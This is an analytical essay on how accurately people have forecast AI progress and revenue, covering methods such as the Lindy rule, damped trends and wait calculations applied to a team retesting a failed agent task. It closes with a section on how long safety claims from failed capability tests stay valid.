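The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to gain widespread use in 2025. Observer cites OpenAI's shopping feature, which produced disappointing results in a trial with Walmart.

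*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in August. By then the revenue forecast was far too low. Todd notes that the scenario put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The biggest error was in public opinion, where far fewer Americans than forecast named technology as the country's most important problem. The update also concedes that China had probably not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that security at the leading companies was worse than the scenario described.

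One part of the scenario may even prove too slow. It had AI making research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was already 1.9 times. Mowshowitz concludes that events are several months ahead of the scenario. But METR's figure includes causes other than AI and covers only one company, so progress may still be slightly behind it.

These forecasters have changed direction more than once. Their expected dates moved later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again in April 2026 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and then, in August, to November 2027. Greenblatt's views changed in the same way. In Redwood Research's *My AGI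 timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought rapid automation of AI research less likely after GPT-5. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he expected faster progress after several models in a row beat his expectations. It is reasonable to respond to new evidence, but these forecasters expected noticeably slower progress in late 2025 than at the start of that year or in spring 2026.

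### Trend lines and expert judgement

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 settled questions, many of which were not about AI. One rule assumed no change, and the other extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules benefited from questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that didn't occur, but assuming no change would have been a terrible forecast on the AI benchmarks.

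The table gives four cases where a trend and a judgement can be compared directly.

| Question | Extended trend | Human judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | under 20 hours | 24 hours | at least 16 hours by April |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.7 or 5.9 hours | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | up to $19 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
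| AI beats the best human forecasters | 2026–2027 | 2028 (superforecasters) | roughly level in July 2026 |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of the 80% horizon, collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. METR's trend since 2019 would raise it to 3.7 hours by the end of the year, and its trend since 2023 would raise it to 5.9. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had forecast six hours.

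The panel also forecast slower progress on longer tasks than the trend implies. Its median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Even at the slow trend since 2019, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by August 2027.

An earlier wave of the panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve at competitive programming. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

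Extending a trend still requires judgement about where it starts and what to measure. Todd admits he often forecast halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when the faster one was right. He also treated every percentage point as equally hard to gain. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. The Wharton researchers predicted a plateau from the shape of the curve, which worked worse than extending either trend.

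People can also rely too much on the newest model. In the survey for 2025, the median FrontierMath forecast made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, while the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate at predicting the next year's benchmark scores than those who expected it later.

### When AI systems forecast

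The last row of the table above is also an overturned failure. In 2025 the newsletter Telling the Future said that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Its *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) withdraws that judgement, and notes that the writer works with an AI forecasting company. In February 2026 the median superforecaster on the expert panel expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). In July the test's designers found AI and superforecasters statistically indistinguishable. People who extended the trend had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

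The forecasting site Metaculus has run repeated contests between a team of the best AI systems and a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question, where zero means a tie:

| Contest | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
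| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

After four contests, AI seemed to be falling further behind, but less than a year later it had nearly caught up. A line fitted to the first four scores would not have predicted this, partly because the questions change each time and the scores vary a lot by chance.

The contest behind the newest result was too small to separate AI from the professionals, so it does not prove that AI is as good as they are. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the separate Metaculus Cup in September 2026, with others second and fifth. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that testing models on questions that have already been settled gives weaker evidence, because the answers can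 leak into what the models read. The payment team could ask an AI system for a forecast, but there is little evidence of how well these systems predict success on a single unusual task.

### Benchmark scores and deployment

Many people think forecasters underestimate AI's performance on benchmarks and overestimate its real-world effects. The 2025 survey is a good test of this view because the same people answered questions about both.

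| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
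| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They also underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but threefold growth from the correct figure would still have produced only $19 billion. Forecasters gave intervals that they considered 80% likely to contain the revenue figure, but only 58% of them did, a worse result than for any benchmark.

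Later forecasts of commercial use were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but that the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. They were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

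So forecasters get different parts of "deployment" wrong in opposite directions. They have underestimated how much people will spend on AI and how much they will use it at work. They have overestimated how quickly it will replace a whole occupation, operate safely without supervision in public, or change public opinion. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar overestimate outside AI. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Capturing that carbon required building expensive plants, whereas people can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out.

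For the payment fault, an agent may produce a repair that passes the tests sooner than the team expects, but the company may take longer than the team expects to let an agent change the live system unattended.

The evidence for either adjustment is weaker than the number of examples suggests. Five of the clearest underestimates concern mathematics: MATH in both the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament, olympiad gold, FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems. A single improvement in mathematical reasoning can make all five forecasts wrong. Most of the rest concern programming or general language tests in the same few years. The misses may reflect only three surprises: the gains from larger language models in 2022, reasoning training from late 2024, and the faster progress of 2026. If surprises were equally likely in either direction, nine independent ones would all go in the same direction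 one time in 256, while three would do so one time in four.

The examples of excessive optimism cover more industries and decades, but people remember them because they failed. Less selective lists show no strong bias in either direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked predictions from a survey of 352 AI researchers about when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged them about right overall after six years. The State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes predictions for the following year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its predictions from 2018 to 2025.

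## How to weigh a continuing trend against a plateau

The payment team can't reliably correct its own estimate using the forecasting record. The team still has to judge how likely AI progress is to continue at its present pace for another six months, and how much that progress will help with the payment fault. Forecasters have several rules for judging whether a trend will continue, but over six months the choice between them makes little difference, and the details of the task matter more.

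### The Lindy rule

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, which says that a trend should continue for about as long as it has already lasted, because an observer has probably not arrived at a special moment. Someone who passes a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago can expect another eruption fairly soon. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

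Suppose the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the trend's life. A trend of age a will end within a further time s only if the observer has arrived in the last s/(a + s) of its life. So

chance of ending within s = s/(a + s).

A seven-year-old trend has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years, which is Alexander's figure. Its chance of ending within six months is 0.5/7.5, or about 7%.

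Alexander counts from 2019, when many people think language model scaling began. But Epoch AI links a clear acceleration to the reasoning models of 2024, and METR found another acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025. In December 2026, these three starting dates give very different answers.

| Start of the trend | Age | Ends within six months | Ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 years | 7% | 22% |
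| Early 2024 | 2.9 years | 15% | 41% |
| October 2025 | 1.2 years | 30% | 63% |

The rows also describe different events. If the fast phase since 2024 ended, progress might only slow to its earlier pace, when METR's time horizon doubled about every 200 days. It would be a true plateau if the whole trend since 2019 ended.

The rule also depends on the observer arriving at a random point in the trend. This is doubtful, because people tend to ask whether a trend will end when it has just been spectacular or when they have seen signs of trouble. The rule is still a useful check on extreme views. Someone who puts the chance of a plateau within six months at 50%, or at zero, needs specific evidence for that estimate.

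### When known limits should count for more

A rule that uses only a trend's age ignores what people know about its causes. Someone who projected Spain's pre-2009 economic growth over the following decade would have been badly wrong, and the collapse of the Spanish property market was a good reason not to make that projection.

Forecasters often mistake the limit of one cause of progress for the limit of the whole trend. Capability kept rising after pretraining stalled, for example. But a new cause may not arrive when an old one runs out. Progress can stay flat for a long time between one S-curve and the next, and AI research went through lean periods in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s.

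Data on other technologies suggest that adding a cause to a forecast may help less than expected. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two ways of forecasting costs. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall as the total number of units produced grows, which is closer to a cause because producers learn from experience. Forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate, and in most cases both forecasts were wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. But production often grows steadily, so knowing it may add little to knowing the date, whereas knowing about a sudden shortage of chips would add far more.

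A known limit should change a forecast a lot only if someone can say when it will take effect and why nothing else will make up for the progress it blocks. METR found no major bottleneck at Anthropic, which supports expecting the trend to continue for the next six months. But OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training runs, which is a reason to expect somewhat less progress than the trend would give.

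### Damped trends

Statisticians have tested a compromise between extending a trend and ignoring it. A damped trend continues in the same direction, but each step is smaller than the one before. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, give the forecast m steps ahead as

level + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ) × trend.

The damping parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the trend continues in a straight line, and at φ = 0 it stops immediately. The method estimates φ from the data, so an erratic trend gets more damping than a steady one.

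Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 series, mostly of company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. One step ahead, the average error was almost the same with damping (8.3%) as with a straight line (8.7%). Eighteen steps ahead, damping reduced the average error from 24.8% to 21.7%.

*Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) reports that in a later set of 3,003 series, the method damped the trend in 84% and left a strong trend in only about 12%. Gardner helped develop the method, but its record in forecasting competitions supports using it as a default. He also cites a review of 30 years of business forecasts, which found that accelerating trends had led to the largest errors. This is a reason to be cautious about extending the steepest recent part of METR's chart.

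AI progress resembles the small group of series with strong trends more than monthly sales. In a smaller sample from 1985, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The method damped the trend in only about a fifth of those yearly series, and its forecasts for them were about as accurate as a straight line. When the trend was strong, forecasts from a rival method that damped every series fell well below the data.

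Gardner also uses φ to estimate how long a trend will last, which is φ/(1 − φ) steps on average before it changes. If that average is seven years, or 84 monthly steps, φ is 0.988. Applying this damping to the logarithm of METR's time horizon would reduce the number of doublings expected over six months by only 4%, but over five years by 29%. Damping therefore hardly affects the forecast for the payment team's next retest, though it matters a lot for a long-range plan.

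Forecasters can average several rules instead of choosing one. In a competition with 100,000 time series, an average of three simple methods, only one of which damps the trend, beat all six entries that relied purely on machine learning, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020).

### Error bands from other technologies

A forecast also needs a range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide it should be by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They treated progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. In its basic form, their model makes the expected squared error proportional to

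τ + τ²/m,

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term grows because shocks accumulate, and the second because the estimated trend may itself be wrong. With m = 5, the typical error is nearly three times as large five years ahead as one year ahead.

The errors in Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts grew with time roughly as this formula predicts, although they were larger because one year's shock tended to carry over into the next. The researchers found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. These results are encouraging for people who extend trends, but the sample favours them because it excludes 13 of the original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, that had shown no statistically clear improvement over the whole period.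 Progress may have stopped in some of those 13.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. On one of the paper's two fitted lines, a technology that improves twice as fast has yearly shocks about 1.65 times as large. If METR's time horizon followed that line, a forecast of 1.4 doublings over six months would typically be wrong by about 0.9 doublings. If it followed the other line, the typical error would be 1.6 doublings. Both figures are rough, because the time horizon grows more than twice as fast as any technology in the sample improved, and it measures capability rather than cost. But they suggest that METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, understates the uncertainty about the next six months.

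### A combined forecast

Suppose the payment team gives its agent a test that reproduces the fault, and its success rate rises from 5% to 20%. The team wants at least 50% and needs to know what to expect from the models available in six months.

At a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would double 1.4 times. With the slope measured for Claude Opus 4.6, each doubling adds 0.41 logits to the technique's chance of success. That would raise 20% to 31%. Single tasks often change faster than the average, and if this one's curve is three times as steep, success would reach 58%. (Claude Opus 4.5's slope would give 34% and 70%.)

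The forecast then needs three judgements. Suppose the team thinks the average curve and the steep one are equally likely, so that expected success is 44.5% if the trend continues and applies to this task. It puts the chance of a plateau at 15%, from the Lindy rule for a trend that began in early 2024. It also puts a 20% chance on the trend not carrying over to the payment fault, perhaps because developers train on other kinds of problem. In either of those cases success stays at 20%. The chance that neither happens is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, and the forecast is

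0.68 × 44.5% + 0.32 × 20% = 37%.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Values tried | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the task's own curve | equal chance of average and triple | average only, triple only | 27% to 46% |
| Doubling time | 131 days | 196.5 days, 88.6 days | 30% to 45% |
| Chance that the trend does not carry over | 20% | 50%, 0% | 30% to 41% |
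| Chance of a plateau | 15% | 30%, 7% | 34% to 38% |

The answer depends most on how steep the task's own curve is and least on the chance of a plateau, although the plateau gets most of the public attention. This is true even though the calculation exaggerates the effect of a plateau by assuming that progress stops completely on the first day.

Over two years, the chance of a plateau becomes more important than the steepness of the curve. Raising that chance from 22% to 63%, the range the Lindy rule gives, lowers the forecast from 61% to 39%, while varying the steepness moves it only between 44% and 58%. Steepness matters less because two more years of growth would take success well above 50% on either curve.

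The chance that success reaches 50% is more useful for the team's decision than the average of 37%. Success reaches 50% only if the curve is steep, the trend continues and the trend applies to this task. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.80, or 34%. A product plan that depends on the next model would therefore fail about two times in three.

The team can better estimate how steep the curve is, without waiting, by running an older model on the same task. A model whose time horizon is two doublings shorter should succeed about 10% of the time on the average curve and 2% on the steep one. Around 80 runs would usually be enough to tell these apart. The estimate assumes the curve keeps its shape and the older model can use the same set-up, but unlike the general rules, it uses evidence about this particular fault.

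### When waiting saves time

Even a correct forecast of improvement doesn't mean the team should wait. The standard analysis of this choice is *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), in which Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked whether astronomers with a fixed budget would finish a long calculation sooner if they waited to buy a faster computer.

Suppose a job takes N months with today's technology and speed doubles every D months. After a wait of s months, the job takes N × 2^(−s/D), so it finishes at

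s + N × 2^(−s/D).

Suppose a job would take N months if started today, and the speed of work doubles every D months. A short wait delays the start but shortens the work by about N × ln 2/D months for each month waited, so waiting finishes the job sooner only if N is greater than D/ln 2, or about 1.44D. For a longer job, waiting 1.44D × ln(N/(1.44D)) months gives the earliest finish, and the work then takes 1.44D months, whatever N is.

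When computer speed doubled every 18 months, delaying a calculation saved time only if it would otherwise take more than 26 months. A 41.2-month calculation would finish soonest if started after a year's wait, but this saved only 3.25 months. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) applied similar reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, where a later, faster ship might overtake an earlier one. Kennedy found that there is a best time to leave, and argued that it is irrational to keep waiting for a breakthrough in propulsion.

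*You should delay engineering heavy research*, an essay for AI safety researchers written around the start of 2025, suggests assuming that coding time halves every year. At that rate, waiting helps only if a project has more than 17.3 months of coding, so shorter projects should start immediately. For a project with 24 months of coding, the best wait is 5.7 months, which would shorten the total time, including the wait, to 23 months.

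The essay recommends delay more often than this because its main aim is to save researchers' effort. A project that takes six months of coding today would take three months a year from now. Waiting that year would delay the finish by nine months but halve the work, which leaves time for other projects. The writer judged that about half of their 2024 papers had come too early. One of them recorded how people attacked and defended models that soon became outdated. But the essay recommends doing some work immediately, such as finding security flaws before attackers do or unblocking other researchers.

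The comparison with starships and supercomputers fails in several ways for AI.

- The formula assumes that today's technology can do the job, only slowly. An agent that can't find the fault will not find it in ten years of trying. If it succeeds one time in twenty and the team can check repairs cheaply, the team can expect a good repair after about twenty runs, which is far quicker than waiting.
- The time horizon doesn't measure speed. A model with twice the horizon can attempt longer tasks, but it may not finish a given task twice as fast.
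- A ship can't change its engine on the way, while a software project can switch to a new model. A reader makes this point below One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, and adds that the project keeps its data, tests and knowledge of the problem.
- People learn by doing the work. The newsletter's writer regrets some years spent building teaching games that AI later made much easier to produce, but admits that he could not have got AI to build them without that experience.

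Being able to upgrade can remove much of the reason to wait. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) does a similar calculation for training an AI model by a fixed deadline. With hardware improving and budgets growing, the best run lasted about nine months, because developers who started later had more money for better chips. If developers could add new chips during the run, the best length rose to 3.6 years, because they no longer had to delay the start to benefit from a larger budget.

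### Deploying, piloting or waiting

A company can also run a small trial while it waits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a pilot and doing nothing over two periods. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, which may benefit when companies experiment with AI, but the argument relies on a simple model that anyone can check.

Suppose installing an agent costs $100,000. It would save $60,000 this year, and an agent designed for next year's models would save an expected $160,000 next year. An agent installed now would get only 40% of that increase, because it is designed for the older model. A pilot costs $10,000, and the company would learn enough from it to raise next year's savings by an eighth. The table shows the total gain over both years, ignoring interest.

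| Choice | Next year's saving is certainly $160,000 | It is equally likely to be $60,000 or $260,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Wait | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Pilot, then decide | $70,000 | $86,000 |

Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because a company that waits can decline to install the agent if models don't improve. It doesn't change the value of deploying now, because a company that deploys now has spent the money either way. In Tewari's model, faster expected progress can also be a reason to postpone full deployment, if an early system would miss most of the benefit. That conclusion reverses if the system is modular enough that its owner can easily replace the AI model. In the uncertain case, deploying now is the best choice if the system captures more than about two-thirds of the improvement.

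The pilot is worth running only if the company learns enough to justify the cost. A good pilot would give the payment team a reliable test for the fault, better logs and a record of why the agent failed, all of which the team could use with any later model.

Safety researchers also have to choose between working now and waiting for stronger models that could help them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that has a 12-month lead and can pause once to move its computing power to safety research. Pausing when AI becomes able to automate coding cuts the modelled chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%, and no later start does better. This is true even if advances in AI make safety research three times as productive, because knowledge gained early protects more of the development that follows. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research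 more productive and early findings would have become outdated. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the benefit of gaining knowledge early also applies outside the model.

### Keeping a failed test and rerunning it

A team that decides to retest later should save a copy of the system in its original state, the agent's instructions, tools and budget, the scoring method, the records of every run, and the model details that the reporting checklists ask for. It should keep the task private so that the solution doesn't enter a later model's training data. It also helps to show that a person can do the task with the same information, which confirms that the task is possible.

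When a new model arrives, the team should change one thing at a time. It can run the new model with the old set-up to see what the model contributed, and run both models with an improved set-up to see whether the old one could have succeeded all along.

How often to rerun depends mainly on cost. Suppose a rerun costs c, each month of unnecessary delay costs v, and the chance that the task becomes possible in a given month is h. If the team tests every T months, it pays c/T a month for tests. Once the task becomes possible, the team takes T/2 months on average to find out, so delay costs about hvT/2 a month. The total is lowest at

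T = √(2c/(hv)).

If twenty runs cost $400, h is 5% and a month's delay costs $10,000, the best interval between tests is about 1.3 months. Major new models don't appear much more often than that, so the team should rerun the test at each release. A trial with paid participants that cost $40,000 would be worth repeating about once a year.

The team should also decide in advance what would count as a change. Twenty runs are easily enough to tell a 5% success rate from 50%, but telling 5% from 8% would take about a thousand runs with each model. Four or more successes in twenty runs are almost certain if the true rate is 50%, but happen only 1.6% of the time if it is 5%.

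False alarms add up over many tests. A laboratory that retries 50 abandoned techniques on each of six new models runs 300 tests. If every technique still works only 5% of the time, about five tests will pass the four-success threshold by luck. Repeating the twenty runs for each test that passes would expose nearly all of these false alarms with little extra work.

### Expiry dates for safety claims

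The same failed test can also be used as evidence that a model is safe. If an AI system fails all 300 attempts at a dangerous cyberattack, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The claim also gets weaker with time, even if the model stays the same, because after its release people outside the company may find better prompts, tools or settings, like the two that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A claim that no available AI can carry out the attack may become false as soon as any developer releases a stronger model.

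A developer can use a success curve to estimate how long a claim about successive models will remain reliable. Suppose regulators would want new safeguards once success reached 10%. On the average curve, rising from 1% to 10% takes 5.9 doublings, or 25 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. On a curve three times as steep, it takes 1.95 doublings, or about eight months. With the faster doubling time of 88.6 days, the steeper curve reaches 10% in less than six months.

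The payment team can plan around a central estimate, but a safety claim should be based on the fast end of the range, because trusting the claim for too long is the worse error. Here, that means the claim should expire after about six months. By that standard, evidence from the summer 2025 biology trial would have been due for a new test by early 2026.

The claim should expire on that date at the latest, and sooner after events such as a stronger model, further training, access to new tools, or a new method that improves results on similar tasks. If the developer hasn't repeated the test by the time the claim expires, it should stop relying on the claim until it has, and use safeguards that would work even if the model could carry out the attack. Another 300 failures would justify a new date, but only if the testers have tried the best methods available at the time.
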